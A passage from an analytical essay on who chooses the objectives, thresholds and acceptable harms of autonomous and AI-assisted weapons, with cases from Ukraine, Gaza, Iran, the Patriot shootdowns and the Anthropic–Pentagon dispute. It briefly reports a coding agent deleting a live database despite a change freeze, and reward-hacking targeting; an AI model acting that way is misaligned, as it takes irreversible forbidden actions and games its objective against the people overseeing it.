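Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a way to calculate the effect of such shared mistakes. The work concerns software security, but the calculation carries over. Let *b* be the probability that the planner misreads a given order and *t* the probability that the checker then misses the error. The share of orders in which an error gets through is

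average(*b*) × average(*t*) + covariance(*b*, *t*),

where the covariance measures how far the two programs have trouble with the same orders.

Suppose each probability averages 10% across all orders. If the difficulties are unrelated, errors get through in 1% of cases. Now suppose that one order in five is ambiguous, and that both probabilities are 50% for ambiguous orders and zero for the rest. The averages are still 10%, but errors get through in 5% of cases, all of them involving ambiguous orders, where a check is most needed.

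There is some evidence that language models fail together in this way. Ghanem describes an experiment in which coding agents built on 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program. Many versions shared failures, which were concentrated where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Using different models for planning and checking helps, but companies train their models on much of the same public material.

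A person is a more independent checker only under some conditions, because an officer who reads the software's interpretation first may adopt it. Ghanem recommends that reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's answer. On the ship, a second officer could write down what "threat" means in this sector and then compare that definition with the software's. This is practical during mission planning, but not in the last minute before an attack.

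### Who wrote it and who may change it

A machine may draft an objective without having the right to decide whether it is correct, just as a solicitor drafts a will but the client decides who inherits. Ghanem calls this right "specification authority" and argues that it belongs to whoever the system is for. Software can check a program against a specification, but the decision about whether the specification is correct belongs to the people or organisation whose requirement it was meant to express.

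This argument is about who is entitled to decide, so a machine's ability to write rewards doesn't refute it. Even in LEARN-Opt, where the machine creates the measure of success, the user can reject the result. A language model might also be better than its owner at finding gaps. For example, it could point out that medical helicopters are missing from the ship's list of categories. The navy would still have to decide whether to add them and how much delay or cost to accept in return.

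But a captain who receives a finished policy and a page of test results may not know that the penalty of 10 exists, which would make the formal right to object to it useless in practice. To have real authority, the captain would need somebody to explain the trade-off in terms an officer can judge, such as how many more missiles will get through for each wrongful shot avoided. The captain would also need the time and competence to question it, and a way to have it changed. Devitt's advance control directives could provide for this if they recorded machine-written values along with human ones. Without such arrangements, the software has what Agrawal and colleagues call real authority, and the captain has only formal authority.

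It is also harder to say whom a weapon is for than whom a company's software is for. A business that specifies its own security system badly will bear much of the loss, whereas the passengers on an airliner suffer from a navy's mistake without having any say in the specification. Van Lier and colleagues ask who may legitimately choose a machine's values when it is impractical for everyone to take part. A navy can reply that it acts for a government that answers to its citizens, but this is a weak answer to passengers from another country. Ghanem's principle is therefore a reason to keep authority over the objective with people, but it does not show that the navy should hold all of that authority.

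Fast decisions are a further difficulty. Ghanem would let a responsible person authorise a class of actions in advance, so that a machine could take them at its own speed, if the organisation could reverse them soon enough. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes, and the company recovered it from a stored copy, but nobody can restore an airliner that has been shot down. Under Ghanem's rule, an action that can't be reversed must wait for approval, and the machine may not take it if there is no time to wait. That would rule out automatic fire on the imaginary ship, even against real missiles. Ghanem wrote the rule for computer networks, and a navy under missile attack would surely reject it. The navy would then need another argument that the captain's authority, exercised hours earlier through a few settings, extends to an irreversible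 shot.

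## Who sets the trade-offs in weapons already in use?

Anyone can look up who chose the penalty of 10 on the imaginary ship, but armed forces seldom name the people who chose a real weapon's target types, area, engagement threshold or acceptable harm. Much of what is known comes from interested parties. Enough information has come out since 2024 to compare a few cases. In the first two, drones apparently attacked with nobody able to stop them.

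### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 *New Scientist* published an account of a Ukrainian test from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, the founder of the drone maker Aero Center. He said the test took place about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, and AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* gives the year as 2024.

Ten quadcopters took about ten minutes to fly three to five kilometres to a chosen stretch of the front. They then switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their recognition software picked out, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area. The operators had no video and could not intervene.

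Piloted drones then inspected the results. Channel 24's *Автономный украинский дрон тайно уничтожал российских солдат* quotes Kokhanovskyy's count as a couple of soldiers and one truck. Later accounts vary. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two soldiers killed, Glavcom reports several, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) reports at least two. All of these probably come from the same remark. Nobody has published footage of the attack. A later inspection can find bodies and a wrecked truck, but it can't establish which weapon hit them or whether one of the soldiers was already wounded or trying to surrender.

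Kokhanovskyy's story should be treated with some caution, because he sells drones and would like permission to use them this way. Ukraine's defence ministry does not allow full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and Kokhanovskyy said officials were discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the rule. Still, it would be an odd story for a company to invent, since it amounts to admitting to a kind of attack that current policy forbids.

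If the account is right, people chose the area, the moment of launch and the rule that everything found there was a target. "Everything" can only mean the kinds of object on the software's list, which the developer has not published. There is also no public figure for the engagement threshold or for acceptable harm to civilians. Distinguishing soldiers from civilians depended almost entirely on the choice of area. If the planners were wrong to think that only Russian troops were there, nothing later in the attack would have corrected the mistake. None of the accounts names the officer who approved the area.

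### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 left physical evidence. It was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft, flying in a group of about six. The main account is a *New York Times* investigation, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises point by point:

- The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
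- Ukrainian air defences detected no radio signals from the group.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, inside Molniya drones.
- The data were not encrypted, so investigators could see the terrain images used for navigation and read code showing which kinds of object the software had been trained to attack.

Nvidia confirmed that the modules reporters had photographed were its own, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

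A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could redirect the drone or call it off, and the code is good evidence of what the software could select, but neither proves what it selected on that flight. The reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and the article shows none from the one that killed people. The Insider says investigators found the modules in the wreckage of other drones, whereas Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* includes this attack among the places they came from. All the forensic findings come from the Ukrainian side, which is at war with the drone's owner.

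The drone also never reached its probable target, the petrol station's propane tanks. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. So the immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been poor flying, not a bad choice of object. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true but incomplete, because they reportedly selected the petrol station too. Unless the station was serving the Russians' enemy in some military way, it was a civilian object, and even a drone with better software that flew perfectly would have attacked the wrong thing.

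The defenders have already begun to exploit the fixed objective. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If this works, someone on the Russian side will have to change how the software recognizes the tanks or choose a different kind of target.

Ukraine is testing similar systems. Its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the *New York Times* that Kyiv had tried a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. No deaths from those tests were publicly known by late August.

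### Lavender's numbers

Israel's Lavender produces names of possible targets, and people decide whether to bomb, so it differs from weapons that attack on their own. Most of what is known about it comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call and based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, the software gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said the numbers kept changing because they depended on where you set the threshold for a Hamas operative. Another was troubled that the training data had included civil defence workers, which meant that whoever chose the examples had made a decision about who counts as a fighter.

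The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved it for wide use. An officer might spend 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. In the first weeks, the army also allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.

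The army denied much of this. It said it doesn't use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one, and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said analysts examine every target independently and officers assess proportionality for each strike. The civilian limit has some support from a December 2024 *New York Times* report on an order from 7 October 2023 that let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack that day but said its forces followed the law. The claims about the error rate and the 20-second checks come mainly from Abraham's sources.

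If the reported figures are right, people could have calculated the trade-off beforehand. An error rate of 10% on 37,000 names means about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. In ten strikes on supposed junior militants, each at the limit of 20 bystanders, on average nine would hit a militant and one would hit somebody else. The rules would then have permitted up to 201 civilian deaths (200 bystanders and the person wrongly targeted) for nine militants, or about 22 each. This is the maximum under those two figures, not an estimate of how many people died.

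The cut-off reveals more about the trade-off than the average accuracy does. If 90% of the names above the cut-off were correct, those just above it were presumably less than 90% likely to be correct. By the threshold formula, accepting them treats a wrongful attack as less than nine times as bad as a correct one is good, even if nobody thought of it in those terms. A limit of 20 bystander deaths works differently from a penalty for each expected death. Unless an officer weighs each case, as the army says, a strike expected to kill 19 bystanders passes as easily as one expected to kill none.

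Lavender only recommends targets, but the reported cut-off and civilian limit are the numbers that an autonomous weapon would need. A programmer could copy both into a weapon, which would remove only the officer's 20-second check. People set the limit on civilian deaths, and a higher limit would raise the toll with or without AI. Critics often blame the software for the scale of the killing in Gaza. The Associated Press reported that civilian deaths soared while American technology companies were helping Israel to track targets, and that this fed fears that the tools were contributing to the deaths.

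### Points for drone crews

Under a scheme Ukraine started in 2024, human drone crews earn points for confirmed strikes and spend them on drones and other equipment in an online state marketplace. The government sets how many points each kind of target is worth, which is something close to writing a reward function for people, though the crews still choose their own targets.

| Result | Points reported in 2025 |
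|---|---|
| Tank damaged | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Mobile rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 |
| Soldier killed | 2, later 6, then 12 |
| Drone operator killed | 25 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 |

Crews submit video of each strike, and officials check it before awarding points. Prisoners are worth a lot of points because Ukraine needs people to exchange for its own captured soldiers.

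Officials raised the value of infantry as Russia came to rely less on armoured columns and more on small groups of soldiers on foot. If a tank stayed at 40 points throughout, its value fell from 20 soldiers to fewer than seven, and then to just over three. Such a change can alter which target a crew chooses. Suppose its next drone has a 20% chance of destroying a tank and an 80% chance of killing a soldier. Attacking the tank would earn 8 points on average, while attacking the soldier would earn 4.8 at the middle rate and 9.6 at the highest. A crew that cared only about points would therefore switch from the tank to the soldier when the rate rose to its highest level, without an order from a commander.

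Fedorov, who ran the scheme as digital minister, told Politico in 2025 that raising the reward from two points to six had doubled the number of Russian soldiers killed in a month. He was describing his own programme, and the number of crews, the supply of drones and the number of Russians attacking could also have changed that month. *The Guardian* later reported that participating crews had killed or wounded 18,000 Russians in September 2025, but many new units were joining the scheme at the time, so that total can't isolate the effect of the points either.

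There are also signs of reward hacking. One soldier complained to the BBC that units spent time trying to claim one another's hits and, to earn more, attacked vehicles that were already disabled. This is only one soldier's complaint, but it closely matches the earlier example of software that hits abandoned trucks to raise its count. Video checks can catch false claims but are less useful against real hits on vehicles that no longer mattered.

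The point values officials publicised do not include a deduction for harming a civilian. Crews are still bound by the law of war and can be punished for breaking it, so the points are only part of their objective. A machine trained on the same point values would have no other objective unless its designers added one.

### When a supplier refuses

In each of these cases an armed force or its contractor set the objective. In 2026 an American supplier, Anthropic, tried to exclude one kind of objective. It had sold its language model, Claude, to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's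 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic gave both technical and moral reasons for keeping the limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that the company was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would go against its founding purpose. The technical objection would weaken as the model improved, but the moral one might not.

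The government held that a supplier should have no say in the matter. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, was more moderate, accepting that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objected to the uncertainty created when a supplier of something essential reserves control over lawful uses. The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for the two banned purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two sides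 were therefore arguing about who would decide, perhaps more than about any imminent weapon.

American policy permits autonomous weapons after review, so "all lawful uses" includes them. That standard leaves the government to judge both whether such a weapon is lawful and whether the software is good enough. Anthropic had a claim to know more about the software, because it had trained and tested the model, but it had no comparable claim to know what the country's defence required. Its position is also weakened by the fact that no voter chose its executives, and another supplier might use the same freedom to impose worse conditions. The government's position has a weakness too, because a buyer who goes ahead after the maker warns that the software isn't reliable enough takes on a good deal of responsibility for what follows.

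The "veto" was also weaker than the word suggests. The California court found that the limit was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or compromise national security systems. Anthropic sued in two courts under different statutes and got opposite results.

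On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the first statute. It added that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. The majority held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

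Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The California court read its statute as requiring a bad motive and found none, while the Washington majority read a different statute as requiring only a reasonable fear that the product might fail when needed. The dissenting judge thought both statutes required malice. In October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case. Unless the court reverses the decision, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but not out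 of the rest of the government.

Neither court decided who should set a weapon's objectives. In practice, a supplier may refuse a use and the state may buy elsewhere. The dispute is about how severely the state may retaliate when a supplier refuses. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. If he had used it, a court might have had to decide who should set the objectives.

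The majority in the Washington ruling relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the model once it was installed, but the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Any company that trains a large model shapes what the model will and won't do, whatever the contract allows. A government that wanted to set every part of the objective itself would have to train the model, or at least be able to inspect and change the training.

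People can also ignore a supplier's refusal. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a group of Russian freelancers who were using Claude to build a swarm of autonomous attack drones. The group had trained a classifier to sort targets into friendly and enemy. Russian equipment was on the friendly list, and one of the target classes was "person".

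### Where the numbers are missing

| Case | What people reportedly chose | Published numbers | What software chose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhmut test | Area, time, and that everything recognised there was a target | None for threshold or acceptable harm | Each target | The developer's account, no footage |
| Zaporizhzhia strike | The petrol station and the kinds of object to attack | None for threshold or acceptable harm | The object to hit | Hardware and code examined by Ukrainian investigators |
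| Lavender | Who counts as a militant, the cut-off, civilian deaths allowed | About 10% error, 15–20 civilians per junior militant | The score for each person | Unnamed officers, with a partial denial by the army |
| Points scheme | The value of each kind of target | 12 per soldier, 40 per tank | Nothing | Officials' statements and press reports |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Whether a supplier could rule out a use | None | Nothing | Court records |

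People made the broad choices in all five cases. There is no sign that software determined on its own that petrol stations were worth attacking, or how many civilian deaths were acceptable to kill a militant. This is some evidence for Goldfarb and Lindsay's view that people set the payoffs, but these cases happened to reach the press or the courts, and secret programmes may work differently.

The detailed trade-offs are known only where people still chose or approved each attack. In the two autonomous cases, nobody outside the programmes can say how certain the software had to be or how it was meant to treat a bystander. It may have had no rule about bystanders, which would also have been somebody's choice. The required certainty is easier to trace, because software that picks out objects by confidence normally stores a confidence threshold as a number. Ukrainian investigators have read the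 Molniya's code, so they may already know its threshold.

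## Do people notice a wrong objective and correct it in time?

A programmer can change an engagement threshold in seconds, but somebody must first find out that it is wrong and tell a person with the authority to change it. On the imaginary ship, a full correction would take seven steps.

| Step | Who does it | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Define success | Naval staff | The definition omits something important, such as the ferry under the falling debris |
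| Record behaviour | The ship's software and crew | The log keeps the shots but not the tracks that the software ignored |
| Compare it with intent | Captain, analysts | They compare it with the written requirement, which may itself be wrong |
| Find the cause | Engineers, investigators | They stop at the officer who was on watch |
| Change the objective | Captain for settings, contractor for rewards and labels | Whoever knows about the fault has no power to fix it |
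| Retest | Test staff | They repeat the old trials, which missed the fault the first time |
| Return to service | Programme office, commander | Some ships keep the old version |

The more often a weapon is used, the faster people have to correct it. If the navy takes 30 days to correct the weapon after an incident, and its ships keep firing on 20 tracks a day, they will fire on 600 tracks under the objective that caused the incident. A new legal review could add to the delay.

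### Wrong objective or wrong identification

After a bad attack, investigators need to know whether the weapon misidentified its target or correctly identified something that people should not have told it to attack. The Zaporizhzhia drone, sent towards a petrol station, seems to have had a wrong objective. More training data, better sensors or an updated database can correct misidentification, but correcting a wrong objective requires someone with the authority to change the target categories, the payoffs or the limits.

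An engagement threshold makes it hard to tell a wrong objective from a faulty classifier. Suppose the navy's ships have fired on 200 tracks that the classifier scored as 0.95 likely to be missiles. If the scores are accurate, about ten of those tracks were not missiles. If investigators find ten wrongful shots, the classifier is working as promised, and the navy accepted those shots when it chose its threshold. It could reduce them by raising the threshold, but more missiles would then get through. If investigators find 40, the scores are wrong, and engineers have to repair the classifier before anyone can judge the threshold.

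A single downed airliner is consistent with both explanations. Investigators can't choose between them without the scores and results of the shots that went well, which a navy won't have if it keeps detailed records only of its accidents.

### What a clean test record proves

Ideally, the navy would find a wrong objective before the weapon went to sea. A weapon that fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing them all. With a 1% failure rate, the chance of passing 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

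If no failures occur in testing, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. Few programmes could run that many outside a simulator.

The trials also have to be independent. If the navy stages ten different raids 30 times each, and the result depends entirely on which raid it is, the 300 runs are only as informative as ten trials. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 26%.

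Trials cover only the conditions that testers thought to stage, however many trials they run. Suppose that 2% of real encounters are of a kind nobody tested, such as airliners diverted by a storm, and that the weapon gets half of these wrong. It will fail in 1% of real encounters even if it has passed a million trials. In war the untested share may grow, because the enemy looks for situations that the testers missed.

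*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that conditions may also change after launch. The paper then applies a theory of industrial accidents, which holds that serious failures keep happening in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one part affects the next with no slack between them. In such systems, a small fault can spread before the operators understand it. Chernobyl and the loss of two space shuttles happened despite backup systems and careful planning.

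Like a reward function, a trial can't reveal a wrong objective if the testers score it by that objective.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes a partial remedy. The Pentagon rates new technology on a readiness scale from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey point out that an AI system could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would also require a system to meet five criteria: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness.

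Alignment here means that the system's objectives, behaviour and outputs match the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that commanders have set. A loitering munition, for example, must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires, and must not look for targets outside its authorisation. Testers would run structured scenarios designed to provoke forbidden actions, and the system would pass if extensive testing showed no violation of certain constraints. Later, software might scan decision logs for signs that the system was departing from its objective.

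Browne and Bailey concede that nobody can fully guarantee alignment and that deciding how much is enough is partly a value judgment. As with any clean record, how much evidence a pass on their test provides depends on the number of trials. The test would be most useful for catching a machine that has learned a different goal from the one its commanders intended. If the commanders' own goal is wrong, a system that pursues it faithfully still passes. The governance criterion goes a little further because it includes monitoring after deployment and a channel for operators to report problems.

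The tests also need an independent check. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports to Congress. In a memorandum of May 2025, Hegseth ordered the director's office cut from 94 people to 46. The order left far fewer people outside the armed services to check whether a test measured the right thing, though it did not halve the amount of testing, because the services run most of the trials themselves. The cut came as the Pentagon was buying more systems that, according to Browne and Bailey, may each need thousands of simulated sorties.

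### Two allied aircraft, 2003

People supervising a weapon in use might catch faults that testing missed. The best-documented failure of such supervision involves the Patriot air defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen in all. CNAS (2017) attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

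The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when its flight path matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply. The aircraft's IFF had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The crew of the battery had about a minute to decide. They fired in what they believed was self-defence, which their rules of engagement allowed.

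The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), spread the causes widely:

- The classification criteria were very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have.
- The rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.
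- The crew's training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and covered generic threats more than false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The battery had not loaded one set of IFF codes that all coalition aircraft used.

If the crew had waited, the inquiry found, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

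This accident involved both kinds of error. The IFF was not working, which was a failure of information. But the radar tracked the Tornado correctly and the track met every criterion for a target, so the criteria, which people had written before the war, were also at fault.

In the American review, the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success at its main task. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage. Judged only by missiles stopped, the system needed no correction. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that the two friendly-fire incidents made up 18% of all engagements in the same war, which led the commanding general of the Army's air defence centre to ask for a separate study of human performance.

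The board thought the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. As a rough illustration, suppose the software catches every real missile but wrongly classifies one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile. In a war with 900 missiles, it would produce only about four false alarms, and a crew would be right to trust it. With nine missiles, the same four false alarms would make up almost a third of all alarms. The software would be equally accurate in both cases, but it would be a mistake to instruct crews in the second case to trust it and fire early.

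People had noticed some of the weaknesses beforehand. The board wrote that IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had ever won enough support for a robust fix. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

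Afterwards the board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, better links between air defence systems, and more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army spent three years implementing and evaluating some of the recommended training and command changes. Britain also began to carry out its inquiry's recommendations, including an IFF check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

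### How much does the operator add?

Giving operators more control helps only if they can do something useful with it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure this. Their score covers responsibility only in the causal sense. It is the share of a system's behaviour that comes from the person and not from the machine:

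Resp = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the outcome, attack or no attack, and *Y* is the machine's classification. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *H*(*Z*) is an observer's uncertainty about whether an attack will follow, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer learns the machine's classification. In Douer and Meyer's weapon example, the person always makes the final decision, so any remaining uncertainty comes from the person.

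For a simple case, suppose the machine classifies half of all objects as targets, and the operator overrules it equally often in both directions.

| Operator overrules the machine | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1 time in 100 | 8% |
| 5 times in 100 | 29% |
| Half the time | 100% |

An operator in the last row decides no better than chance. The score therefore measures the operator's influence, and a high score does not indicate good judgment.

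Douer and Meyer then calculate what a perfectly rational operator would do, given how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. When the two are equally good, the operator's share is between 40% and 80%. It falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as good, even though the operator is allowed to veto any attack. Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping humans in the loop can be misleading, because it makes a person answerable for attacks they have little influence over.

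In one of their results, the operator's share rises to between 40% and 50% if the operator and the machine's designers value the outcomes very differently, even when the machine is three times as good at recognising targets. A rational operator then has a reason to overrule the more accurate machine, because it was built to pursue a different objective. On the imaginary ship, the captain might care much more about airliners than the engineers did, but would have to know about that difference to act on it.

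The model assumes stable conditions and ignores time pressure. It also assumes that the operator knows exactly how reliable the machine is, but in practice people often misjudge this.

### Experiments on over-reliance

Psychologists call the habit of relying too much on a machine's advice automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid caught 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it caught 97% of the same events. Many students with the aid also followed its wrong advice when it contradicted gauges they knew were accurate.

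Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied the question using a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults, in representative samples from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. After they answered, some received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The description of the adviser's competence also varied. Participants could then change their answer.

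People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own ability also affected how much they relied on the AI.

The participants were ordinary members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong, so the results may not carry over to trained crews. People who know a lot about AI also differ from others in many ways, and the study does not prove that teaching someone more would change how much they rely on it. Still, the results are a reason to worry about short courses, because an afternoon's introduction to AI could move soldiers from mild distrust into the range where over-reliance is worst.

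### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children.

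This attack is the clearest recent case of people failing to correct a machine-assisted decision in time, although an autonomous weapon did not carry it out. The site reached the target list through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software that combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff choose and coordinate targets. Staff, lawyers and commanders traditionally review each target after that.

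Anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described an accumulation of smaller mistakes. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as part of the compound. Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and that it had painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019, almost seven years before the strike, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the database that supplies targets, so the observation never reached anyone who could act on it.

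The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, with more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven cut the staff's work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some personnel expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not say why. The personnel's mistake resembles that of Skitka's students, who assumed that nothing was wrong when they got no warning.

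Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90%, and the team at Central Command, which ran the attack, had gone from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the school. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error, but one person could hardly have reviewed the whole list. Working 12 hours a day for a week, that person would have had about five minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a claim from CNN's sources that senior commanders ignored warnings about outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency".

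A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. After the strike, however, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. This suggests that the check was feasible and that nobody had asked for it in time, though it doesn't show that Palantir had neglected a duty.

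Maven also uses Anthropic's Claude. In *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, told Manson and Chang that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had in this strike. He believed that a human had made the final decision, as the company's principle requires. If a supplier cannot find out whether its model contributed to a disaster, it cannot correct the model.

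The strike was mainly a case of misidentification. The planners wanted to hit a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, and a current database entry would probably have saved the school. But the demand for 1,000 targets in a day was also an objective, and the officials say it took away time in which somebody might have noticed the error. Updating the Minab entry would not remove that time pressure, so other outdated entries could still go unnoticed.

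The inquiry has moved slowly. It began in March, and the investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN's sources. Members of Congress demanded publication in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By September, officials were saying the report had been almost complete for several months. The Pentagon had still not released it on 26 November, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. UN investigators have concluded that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

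### What a count of hits leaves out

The American military assesses the damage from a strike in stages. In the earliest stages, analysts check basic facts, including whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. They completed these stages within a week for the strike on the school at Minab. The strike presumably counted as a success by this measure, because the missiles hit the place that planners had chosen.

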